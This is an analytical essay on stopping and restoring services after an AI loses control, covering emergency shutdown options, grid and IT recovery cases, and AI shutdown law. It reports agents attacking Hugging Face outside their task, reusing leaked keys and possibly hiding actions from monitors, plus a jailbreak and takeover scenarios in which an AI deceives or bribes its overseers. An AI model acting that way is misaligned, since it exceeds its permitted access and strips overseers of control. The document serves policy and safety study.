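A government that could not stop an AI any other way might consider measures that affect the whole world. Vermeer (2025) examines three such measures for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* and finds none reliable. They would also leave very different kinds of damage.

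The most destructive option is an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons detonated in space. It could destroy electronics and catastrophically damage power lines and connected equipment. Recovery would depend on manufacturing as well as repair. Factories build large transformers to order, and a replacement can take more than a year even when the factories have power. Other countries might also mistake the detonations for a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer considers the damage to electronics so uncertain that the AI might survive after people had crippled the systems they needed to fight it.

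Shutting down the internet would leave the equipment intact, so in principle engineers could reverse the shutdown. In the meantime, it would disrupt finance, emergency services, traffic control and the computers that run factories and utilities. The shutdown would contain the AI but not remove it, and people would have to organise the removal without the internet.

The remaining option is to release other software against the AI. One version, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power the AI needs. Another would find and delete the AI's copies. Either would do less physical harm than a pulse. Vermeer would prefer a kill switch in the vermin but treats it as optional, partly because the AI might find the switch and use it. He also suggests that recovery might be a secondary concern at that point. This is understandable in an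 emergency, but the survivors might then have two kinds of self-copying software to remove.

### Restarting a dead power grid

The recovery from the Iberian blackout is the best recent example of restoring a whole region's power from almost nothing, though AI had no part in the blackout. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from the association of Europe's grid operators, attributes it to several interacting weaknesses, especially in Spain's voltage control. Rising voltage made generators disconnect, which pushed the voltage higher and disconnected more of them. According to POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the grid lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation in about 78 seconds. More than 50 million people lost electricity.

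Most power stations can't start without electricity, because they need it for pumps, controls and the magnets in their generators. After a total blackout, operators have to begin with stations capable of a black start, which means starting without power from the grid. These are often hydroelectric. A battery or a small diesel engine opens the gates, and falling water drives the generator. The station then sends power along a line to a larger station that cannot start alone, and to some nearby customers. Together they form a small, separate working grid called an island.

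An island is fragile because supply and demand have to match at every moment. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency, normally 50 hertz in Europe, falls. Before the controls react, it falls each second by about

(*P* × 50) / (2 × *H* × *S*) hertz,

where *P* is the extra demand, *S* is the capacity of the running generators and *H* is the number of seconds for which the energy in their spinning parts could supply full output. Suppose operators connect a town that uses 25 megawatts to an island with 500 megawatts of generators, and *H* is 4 seconds. The frequency drops by about 0.3 hertz per second, so within a little over three seconds it would reach 49 hertz, the level at which European grids start disconnecting customers automatically. On a grid with 25,000 megawatts, roughly Spain's demand that day, the same town would have one-fiftieth of the effect. Operators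 therefore reconnect customers in small blocks and join islands together as soon as they can. Before they connect two islands, they have to match their voltage and frequency and the timing of their cycles.

Spain also had outside help. The earlier times in this table come from Wikipedia's *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, and most of the later ones come from Power Peak Digest, a trade magazine, and Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs Spain's transmission grid.

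| Local time | Time since collapse | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 12:44 | 11 minutes | A line from France brings power into Spain |
| 13:04 | 31 minutes | The link with Morocco is back |
| By 13:30 | Under an hour | Spanish hydroelectric stations begin black starts |
| 13:35 | 1 hour | A second line from France is back, in the east |
| 15:30 | 3 hours | Eight islands are running in Spain |
| 16:11 | 3 hours 38 minutes | The first Portuguese station manages a black start |
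| 17:26 | 4 hours 53 minutes | The second Portuguese station manages one |
| 18:36 | 6 hours | A line from Spain brings power into Portugal |
| 00:22 | 11 hours 49 minutes | Portugal's transmission grid is fully restored |
| 04:00 | 15 hours 27 minutes | All of Spain's transmission substations have power |
| 07:00 | 18 hours 27 minutes | 99.95 per cent of Spanish demand is restored |

FAU (2025), from the University of Erlangen–Nuremberg, also describes the links with France and Morocco as crucial, along with gas and hydroelectric stations. Portugal borders only Spain, so for the first six hours it had no neighbour to draw power from. This makes it the closest comparison with a continent-wide shutdown. Portugal needed more than three and a half hours just to get its first power station running.

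Operators restored power quickly, but their plan was weaker than the speed suggests. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that the regulator called the recovery "swift and effective" but found that nobody had ever fully tested the process. Some power stations in the plan were unavailable when needed, so operators had to use others. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* adds that some black-start units failed. If one station in five fails, a district with one station has a 20 per cent chance of staying dark, while a district with three has a chance of less than 1 per cent, provided the stations fail independently. Testing is the way to find faults that stations share. ENTSO-E's investigators want black-start tests every three years and after major changes to a station's controls, according to Digital Substation.

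A shutdown to stop an AI would be easier to reverse than the blackout in one respect. Because it would be deliberate, operators with enough time could keep the black-start stations running and protect the equipment. In most other respects it would be harder. In Spain the machinery was undamaged, the operators could trust their computers, and everybody wanted the power back immediately. After an AI incident, the authorities might have to keep some areas dark for days or weeks while staff searched for copies of the AI. If neighbouring countries had also shut down, they could not supply power for the restart, as France did for Spain.

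### CrowdStrike: a quick fix and a slow repair

The software failure of 19 July 2024 shows how long recovery can take even when the cause is known and the remedy is simple. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. The computers crashed because the update made CrowdStrike's program try to read a 21st item from a list of 20. Microsoft estimated that the update disabled 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. Airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters were among those affected.

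CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. But most machines that had already crashed kept crashing at startup, so they couldn't stay online long enough to receive the correction. Someone had to start each one in safe mode or a similar recovery state and delete the faulty file. On 25 July, six days after the failure, CrowdStrike's chief executive reported that more than 97 per cent of installations of the affected type were working again.

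The labour required is easy to underestimate. If each repair takes 15 minutes, 40,000 machines need 10,000 hours of work, or twelve and a half days for a hundred technicians working eight hours a day. Delta Air Lines' chief executive said its staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, and the airline cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The program that assigns crews to flights also could not keep up with the number of changes, so Delta had planes and crews but did not know how to match them. American Airlines received the same faulty update but was flying almost normally by the weekend.

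This failure was much simpler than an AI incident, because one bad file with a known name caused it and nothing was trying to put the file back. Administrators might also have to repair machines by hand after an AI incident, in that case because the AI could have taken over their remote repair tools. Gruetzemacher's safe mode would have the same bottleneck if a technician had to visit every machine. A data centre could avoid this with a separate control network, provided the AI had never been able to reach it.

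### Power, telecoms and computing

Many companies hit by the CrowdStrike failure had encrypted their disks, so technicians needed a recovery key for each machine before they could repair it. Some companies had stored the keys on servers that had also crashed, so they had to repair those servers first. In the worst case, that repair required a key that was stored on the crashed servers.

Whole societies have the same problem on a larger scale, because their essential services depend on each other. Grid operators need telecoms to give instructions to power stations and computers to work out which lines can safely carry power. Telecoms need electricity, and data centres need both. During the Iberian blackout, many mobile phone masts stopped working in the afternoon as their batteries ran down. If a mast has four hours of battery and power takes sixteen hours to return, people nearby, including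 any repair crews who rely on mobile phones, have no signal for twelve hours.

Breaking such a circle requires some equipment that works without the other services. Black-start stations do this for the power grid. Telecoms might use radios with their own generators, and computing might use printed instructions and recovery keys kept in a safe. Each backup has to last until the service it replaces returns. A telephone exchange with fuel for two days would easily have outlasted the blackout in Spain, but it would run out if the authorities kept the power off for a week to contain an AI. The plan would then have to include fuel deliveries, which depend on pumps, payments and phones.

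After an AI incident, staff would also need to know which computers to trust. Before using the grid's control computers, they would want to check them with equipment the AI could not have touched. They could then restore power to a limited area, along with the communications the grid needs, and extend both as they checked more machines. AI data centres should probably come last, because restoring their power could restart the AI. But ordinary businesses rent space in some of the same buildings and may keep their staff lists and recovery plans there. To recover before those buildings have power again, they would need copies somewhere else.

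### Fallback operation and lost skills

While the computers are off, people have to do the work some other way. Maersk's staff took bookings by hand in 2017, when many of them still knew how the process worked. Falling back on manual work gets harder the longer an AI system has been doing the job.

Doctors in Poland may already have lost some skill after working with AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), published in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres. They compared bowel examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen. The share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4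 per cent.

The doctors may have become less attentive because they were used to the system's help, but the study can't prove it. Nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, so the later patients may have had fewer growths. The doctors were also busier, carrying out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Tiredness could explain some of the decline. If the effect is real, though, it appeared within months and in specialists who had each performed more than 2,000 examinations.

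In Gruetzemacher's framework, a society that has lost such skills through long dependence on AI, and can no longer manage without it, may already have lost control, even if no system has misbehaved. Switching the AI off would then cause the disaster that the shutdown was supposed to prevent.

Regular practice is the obvious remedy. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because heavy use of the autopilot could weaken their ability to recover the aircraft from trouble. A hospital could likewise schedule some examinations without AI and monitor the detection rate. Patients on those days may get slightly worse care, while the benefit comes only in an outage. Practice is easiest to justify for services that people can't do without for even a few hours.

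Planners should also count the work that piles up during an outage. Suppose an office receives 1,000 benefit claims a day and can handle all of them with AI but only 400 without it. After a five-day outage, it is 3,000 claims behind. If it can handle 1,100 a day once the AI is back, it needs another 30 days to catch up. The office would meet a recovery time objective of five days when the system restarts, though some people would wait weeks longer for their money.

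### Whether anything would be left to recover

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would consider most of this planning irrelevant. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that an AI far more capable than people, built with anything like today's methods, would have goals that nobody intended and would kill everyone while pursuing them. It would have good reason to hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. Engineers normally make a technology safe by learning from its early failures, but nobody would survive the first failure of such an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international halt to the development of such systems.

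Gruetzemacher accepts that some losses of control would be impossible to reverse, but he thinks people can reduce the number of such cases. He argues that people do not need to outsmart a superintelligent system if they can make it depend on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get around. For example, robots could have hardware that stops them working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic code from equipment under human control. Power stations could have physical shutdown switches that no software can override. Each such measure might make an otherwise impossible recovery possible, though extremely costly.

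The reply is strongest where the limit is physical, because a robot without power stops however clever the system that controls it. It is weaker where people hold the codes and operate the switches, because an AI might deceive, bribe or threaten them. Gruetzemacher accepts that an AI could still try persuasion but considers its success uncertain. Engineers also make mistakes when they turn sound mathematics into working equipment. OpenAI's test agents found weaknesses in almost all of the connections the company had left open after July, although it knew by then what its models could do. Those barriers were software rather than the hardware Gruetzemacher has in mind, but most of that hardware does not exist yet. He is unsure which organisation could manage the work, and says many of the measures may have little effect unless countries adopt them worldwide.

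His optimism rests largely on other work from RAND, which argues that practical safeguards could protect critical infrastructure even against a superintelligence. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if this were true, the same safeguards would also stop a terrorist, a hostile state or an AI company that tried to seize power with a superintelligence, and even freely downloadable models would no longer threaten humanity's survival. A claim with such large consequences needs strong evidence, but so far only a preliminary argument supports it. Vermeer, who helped write that argument, is much less hopeful about stopping an AI that has already spread. He concludes that existing tools may not work, so prevention is essential.

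Gruetzemacher also hopes that strong defences would deter an AI from trying to take over, because it would be less certain of succeeding. This could work on a system that can wait. But he notes that a system expecting its developer to replace it soon might take large risks, since it would have little to lose.

Yudkowsky and Soares have not shown that recovery is always impossible. Their argument concerns systems far beyond human ability, and a less capable one could do enormous damage and still make mistakes that let people stop it. Suppose recovery were impossible in four catastrophes out of five, and a good plan would raise the chance of recovery in the remaining one from 30 to 60 per cent. The plan would then raise the overall chance of recovery from 6 to 12 per cent, which is a large gain when so many lives are at stake.

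That gain would be easy to lose if the plan made people complacent. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the plan lowers the chance of an unrecoverable one from 9.4 to 8.8 per cent. But if developers took slightly more risk because they believed that society could recover, and the chance of catastrophe rose to about 10.7 per cent, the chance of an unrecoverable one would return to 9.4 per cent even with the plan.

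## Government plans and powers: who ends the emergency

After a widespread shutdown, someone has to decide when the danger has passed and services may return. If a government ordered the shutdown, the developer can't make that decision alone. An emergency plan has to specify who may order a shutdown, who may lift it, what evidence they need, and who pays to restore what the incident and the shutdown damaged. Most government plans and laws on AI cover who may order a shutdown much better than they cover the rest.

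### A government stop and return, June 2026

The US government has already forced Anthropic to withdraw a leading AI model and later allowed it back. The case was far from a catastrophe. Officials worried that people would misuse the model, but it had not escaped human control, and Anthropic knew of no resulting harm.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a few trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that made it identify flaws in software. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, to bar all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

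On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and an older model answers those instead. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

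It is less clear why the government changed its mind. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that nobody had explained which changes or assurances were decisive. According to a Financial Times report cited in *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5*, Lutnick told Anthropic that he had lifted the restrictions after it committed to finding and addressing security risks. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and computing power for research. Officials may have relied on the repair, the promises or both, so another developer in the same position would not know what it had to prove.

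### Emergency plans from RAND, China and Japan

In a July 2025 RAND report on loss of control, Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They also want developers to practise their escalation procedures regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Their main recommendations do not assign anyone to lift those measures or pay for the damage. They do call for validated safety cases, which could serve as evidence for a restart if someone other than the developer validated them.

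China has a more complete structure. Its Emergency Response Law divides every emergency into four phases, the last of which is recovery and reconstruction. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that a national emergency plan in February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI services and set out four levels of severity.

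Chapter 6 of the law, on recovery, sets rules for two of the matters that other plans leave open. The government leading the response must end its emergency measures once the threat is under control or gone. Local governments can ask the level above them for money and supplies to rebuild.

The condition for ending the measures suits a flood better than a runaway AI. Gruetzemacher recommends that authorities neutralise a runaway AI before they lift containment. Chinese officials could still do this, because the law also requires them to continue any measures needed to prevent a further emergency.

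Zhang and colleagues focus on the phases before an emergency. They propose that regulators require frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to particular safeguards if tests show its model has dangerous abilities. They compare this to building codes that require fire-resistant construction, as opposed to fire escapes. The same policies could also cover a model's return to service, because a developer that can specify which test result triggers a safeguard can probably specify which result would justify removing it.

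The guidance from Japan's AI Safety Institute is mainly for organisations that use AI, so their own executives and security staff decide when to stop and restart a system. The institute rates an organisation on two abilities. Observability is how well staff can see what the AI system is doing and why. Controllability is how well they can limit the effects, and it covers containment, eradication and recovery. If staff have control but can't see the cause, the institute expects them to take excessive countermeasures, such as shutting down everything. They would also have trouble knowing when to switch systems back on.

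### Powers in law

The table compares the main legal powers and the voluntary White House accord as they stood at the end of November 2026. None of them provides money for restoration.

| Measure | Status | Who can order a stop | Who can lift it | Test for lifting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | European Commission | Not stated, presumably the Commission | None |
| US export controls, as used in June | Withdrawn for both models | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | An evaluation of "diversion risks" |
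| US AI Kill Switch Act, proposed section 2220F | In a House committee | Secretary of Homeland Security | The Secretary or a federal appeals court | None |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | In force since January 2026 | No emergency power | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No emergency power | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September, voluntary | No legal power | Not applicable | Not applicable |

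The European Commission holds the strongest AI-specific power in force. Article 93(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act lets it ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also reaches customers who already have the product. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

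Article 93(3) comes closest to providing an ending. If a provider in talks with the Commission offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. But these talks take place before the Commission requests a measure, so the paragraph is mainly a way to avoid a withdrawal. The article sets out no procedure for returning a withdrawn model to the market.

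The Commission's procedural rules, Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, do not fill this gap directly. Article 1, as published by the European Commission, limits the regulation to evaluations of models and to proceedings that may end in a fine. The regulation covers how such proceedings open and close, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), but closing a case about a fine does not establish that a model is safe. The rules could still be useful for a return, because they let the Commission bring in independent experts and require access to the model. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* reported that the draft extended that access to source code and weights.

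California and New York have focused on making developers report incidents. Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, added by Senate Bill 53, gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Zhang and colleagues put New York's deadline at 72 hours. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the law's start date as 1 January 2027.

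These deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident, which may take longer than any later step. In July, OpenAI's alarm came eleven and a half days after its agents regained internet access. California's report must give the date, a plain description of the incident, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, but not how the developer repaired the fault. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act also requires developers of the riskiest models to report possible corrective measures.

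Six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord with President Trump (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor could in principle check a restart after an incident, but the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company could go ahead over the auditor's objections.

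### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congress is considering a much more detailed power to stop a model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would add section 2220F to the Homeland Security Act. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

Subsection (c)(1) would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, to order a developer to restrict or shut down a model. The developer would have to preserve the weights and records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify compliance through audits or inspections.

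Parts of the bill would help with recovery. Keeping the weights allows investigators to study the fault. In writing its rules, the department would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether developers should be able to move customers to a backup system or an earlier model. But its inspectors would check only that the developer had carried out the order. The bill has no test for whether a model can return to service, and an order would have no expiry date.

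A developer could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The developer could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. These routes suit a company that believes the order was wrong from the start. A company that accepted the order and spent three months repairing its model would have missed both deadlines. It could still ask the Secretary to lift the order, but the bill would give it no right to an answer.

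The penalties also apply to companies that defy an order but not to the department if it leaves one in place too long. A company that defied an order for 18 days, as long as the June controls lasted, could owe 360 million dollars at the maximum rate of 20 million a day.

The bill defines loss of control far more broadly than Bengio and colleagues do. Its definition would cover a model that pursues a goal its developer did not intend or changes its own safety restrictions, even if the developer could easily switch it off. But the incident has to occur outside structured testing. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the Hugging Face attack, which began in an evaluation, might not have qualified. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI never released the main model behind the attack.

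As of 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The original version of a competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new obligations on incident reporting and outside audits. One of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws.

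### Expiry dates and money

The Homeland Security Act, which the Kill Switch Act would amend, already has a better way to end an emergency. Under section 2233, the Secretary of Homeland Security can declare a significant cyber incident, and the declaration lapses after 120 days unless the Secretary renews it. A declaration also opens a recovery fund, which can pay for replacement hardware and software. A break-in to important networks by an AI system might qualify as a significant cyber incident.

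Congress gave that fund 100 million dollars over five years, less than half of what NotPetya cost Maersk alone. Making the developer pay would give it more reason to be careful, but a catastrophe could cost more than the company owns. The six-week network shutdown in the example above would cost 210 billion dollars. A government that ordered such a shutdown would probably have to pay for much of the restoration, at least at first, because hospitals and power companies could not wait for the courts to decide who was liable.

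An expiry date also creates a risk that an order to keep a dangerous model offline will lapse because an official misses a deadline, allowing the developer to legally bring the model back. Congress could reduce that risk by keeping the order in force while a court decides whether to extend it, and by requiring the department to publish its reasons each time it asks for more time.

### Copies and victims in other countries

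An American order can stop a model everywhere if the model runs only on its developer's servers. In June, Fable 5's users around the world lost access because of a decision their governments had no say in. But if a model had copied itself to a data centre abroad, the Secretary could not use the Kill Switch Act to make the centre's owner delete the copy. The bill allows investigations outside the United States only where other applicable law permits them. A recall under Article 93 would not affect copies outside the EU either.

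Officials would need help from the country where the copy was. One route is the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the United States, Japan and most EU countries have joined but China has not. Article 35 requires each member to keep a contact point available day and night, and Article 29 lets one member ask another to preserve stored data. Preserving data helps investigators, but recovery may also require deleting it. The convention is also meant for criminal cases, and a model may escape without anyone committing a crime.

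On 25 September 2026, after a summit between the two countries' presidents, the United States announced a separate channel with China for AI incidents. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two governments would also hold regular talks. The channel could help early in a crisis, since officials in RAND's exercise had to choose between confronting China and asking for its help.

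To search for copies of the model during recovery, the two governments would have to exchange more than a warning. Each would need to know what the model's files looked like and which stolen credentials it might be using. A digest, the short fingerprint that Hugging Face used to check its software, would reveal almost nothing about how the model works, but it would not match a copy that had changed. To search for altered copies, a government might have to share details it regards as secret. It might also prefer not to admit that its company's model had escaped.

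The countries would also have to agree on when to reconnect. If one country cleared its networks in ten days and its neighbour needed sixty, the faster country could stay disconnected from its neighbour for another fifty days, which would badly disrupt trade, or reconnect and risk reinfection. It could restore its internal services first and allow only limited traffic across the border, but it would still need a way to check that its neighbour's networks were clean. None of the plans or laws above sets out such a check.

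Victims may not know that they need to recover. The Kill Switch Act would require a developer to notify a model's operators and users, but Hugging Face was a victim of a model it had never used. The reports California requires go to state authorities, so a hospital in another country would depend on those authorities or the developer to pass the information on.

### The dispute over who should approve a restart

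Supporters of outside approval argue that a developer should not be the only judge of its own model, because it loses money while the model is off and outsiders cannot easily check its evidence. Air travel offers a precedent, since Boeing needed the FAA's approval before the 737 MAX could carry passengers again. Lieu wants the federal government to have "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that several advocacy groups support his bill, including ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. The bill would give an outside authority control over shutdowns, but it leaves almost everything about restarts to the Secretary's discretion.

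Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government would use the power well. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he calls it "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". He also expects companies to meet the government's standard and then stop, when they might otherwise have competed on safety. That worry is reasonable for a fixed checklist, but it applies less to a restart decision based on a particular fault, because the company would have to deal with whatever had gone wrong.

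Thierer also describes the Hugging Face attack as a system doing what it was directed to do. But METR found that many of the agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Anthropic complained that the June letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It later tested several other models and found that all of them could produce the same attack demonstration as Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, though CAISI's favourable view of the safeguards gives the finding some support.

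OpenAI was in a similar position that month, when the White House asked it to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the company agreed but did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

Delay is the easiest objection to measure. The June suspension was costly for Anthropic, and critics said it gave Chinese developers time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how good the reviewers are. Suppose a repaired model has a 1 per cent chance of causing 50 billion dollars of harm, and each day offline costs 30 million dollars. The expected harm is 500 million dollars, so a review that was certain to catch the fault would justify a delay of up to about 17 days. A review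 with a 50 per cent chance of catching it would justify only about eight days. Hiring better reviewers might therefore improve safety more than giving weak ones more time.

The decisions to stop and restart an AI model require different expertise, which is a reason to give them to different people. An order to stop may have to come within hours, with little evidence, from someone with the authority to disrupt many services. The decision to restart can usually wait for tests, and it requires people who understand how a repair can appear to work and still fail. The Secretary of Homeland Security could keep the power to stop a model, while a technical body such as CAISI judged whether the model had met a published restart condition.

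This would not fully prevent political misuse. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so the administration that ordered a stop could pressure the people reviewing it. A company that had passed a published test could at least show a court the result, which Anthropic could not do in June. An administration that wanted its country's companies to stay ahead could also approve a restart too soon. Courts would be less likely to catch that mistake, since the company would have no reason to sue.

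## What the cases share, and how planning differs from disaster recovery

Anyone writing a restart condition for an AI system can learn only from past restart decisions, and the table lists the main ones. All of them dealt with situations smaller or simpler than a loss of control, and none involved an AI model escaping its developer and continuing to run elsewhere.

| Decision | Did those in charge know the cause? | Was there a sound state to return to? | Who judged? | On what evidence? | Did the trouble return? |
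|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restarts tests, 7 July 2026 | Only the flaw in the server | For the server, not for the model | OpenAI | Security fixes, three failed attempts to get online | Yes, within hours |
| OpenAI restarts its largest run, 28 August 2026 | In part | No, OpenAI added controls | OpenAI | Smaller runs, new monitoring | Probably, 23 days later |
| OpenAI restarts training, 1 October 2026 | Yes, a configuration error | No, OpenAI took the models offline | OpenAI | Attacks on the environment by its own agents | No report of it by 18 November |
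| Anthropic's phased return, August 2026 | In part | No, Anthropic added controls | Anthropic | A condition for each kind of work | No report of it |
| Hugging Face rebuilds, July 2026 | Yes, the flaws the agents used | Yes, clean software images | Hugging Face | Closed flaws, matching digests | No report of it |
| Claude Fable 5 returns, July 2026 | Yes, a jailbreak | No, Anthropic added a classifier | US Commerce Department | Government tests and company promises | No report of it |
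| GPT-4o rollback, April 2025 | Not fully | Yes, the previous version | OpenAI | Recent public use | Unclear, as OpenAI had no test for it |
| 737 MAX keeps flying, November 2018 | In part | No | FAA | A revised emergency procedure | Yes, a second crash |
| 737 MAX returns, November 2020 | Yes | No, Boeing changed the design | FAA, then other regulators | Tests and a review of the whole system | Not that fault, but a panel blew out in 2024 |
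| Cruise seeks to return, 2024 | Yes | No, Cruise wrote new software | California's DMV, which made no final decision | Supervised driving | Cruise closed first |
| Maersk rebuilds, 2017 | Yes | Yes, by luck | Maersk | Rebuilt machines that worked | No report of it |
| US agencies after SolarWinds, 2020–21 | Yes | Yes, but hard to date | CISA and the agencies | Completed eviction steps, monitoring | Hard to tell with a hidden intruder |
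| Iberian grid restarts, April 2025 | No, investigators explained it later | Yes, undamaged equipment | Grid operators | Steady voltage and frequency | No |
| CrowdStrike repairs, July 2024 | Yes | Yes, once staff deleted one file | Each affected company | Machines that started normally | No |

### Patterns across the cases

Two of these decisions failed badly, OpenAI's in July 2026 and the FAA's in November 2018. In both cases, the model or flight software that had done the damage stayed in use almost unchanged.

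Recovery does not always require knowing the cause. Spain restored power long before investigators could explain the blackout, and OpenAI restored the older GPT-4o before it fully understood why the newer version flattered users. Both could return to something that had recently worked, and neither the grid nor the chatbot would find new ways around the repair. In July, however, OpenAI had no good explanation of the model's behaviour and no earlier version it had reason to trust.

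A sound copy also makes recovery much faster. Maersk, Hugging Face and OpenAI (for GPT-4o) each had one and restored service within days or weeks. Boeing had no sound version of MCAS to restore, and the aircraft that used it stayed grounded for 20 months.

Another pattern is that companies failed to share, record or act on important information. OpenAI staff had seen the message board in May, but the leaders of the July repair did not know about it. Some of the Cruise employees who briefed officials had not watched the full video. Boeing's workers opened a door plug without recording it, and Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct warnings about training environments. Because it appears at four companies in three industries, this is probably the best-supported lesson in the table. Before a restart, somebody should ask everyone who worked near the failed system what they saw.

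The case for outside approval rests mainly on the 737 MAX. California's regulators never had to make a final decision about Cruise, and the US government did not explain which evidence had persuaded it to allow Fable 5 back. The FAA's example is also weak evidence of how an outside body without the FAA's staff and legal powers would perform.

All that is known about recovering from large groups of agents comes from one incident. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, quotes a description of the Hugging Face attack as the first known case of an "automated agent collective" attacking without authorisation. There is only one observed case, on 19 July, of a different model picking up keys that earlier agents had left behind. Planners should allow for both group attacks and the reuse of keys by other models, but they can't tell from one incident how common either will be.

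The entries that read "no report of it" deserve some caution, because the companies were mostly reporting on themselves. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards. But a month with no reports is weaker evidence that nothing happened if the monitors could have missed that many actions.

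### What standard plans assume

Disaster recovery planning developed around events like fires and floods. NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* reserves the term "disaster recovery plan" for major, usually physical disruptions that keep an organisation out of its main site for a long time. Under such a plan, the organisation restores its computing at another site. Government agencies also have continuity plans for running their essential functions elsewhere for up to 30 days.

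ISO 22301, the international standard for business continuity, is broader and does not depend on relocating. An organisation works out how soon the loss of each activity would become unacceptable, sets a time for resuming it at some minimum level, and practises the plan. The plan succeeds if the service is back by that time.

Moving to a second site works after a fire because the fire stays at the first. But if the second site holds an up-to-date copy of the first, it also has the faulty model, the agents' altered settings and any passwords they planted. Maersk's domain controllers had the same weakness in 2017.

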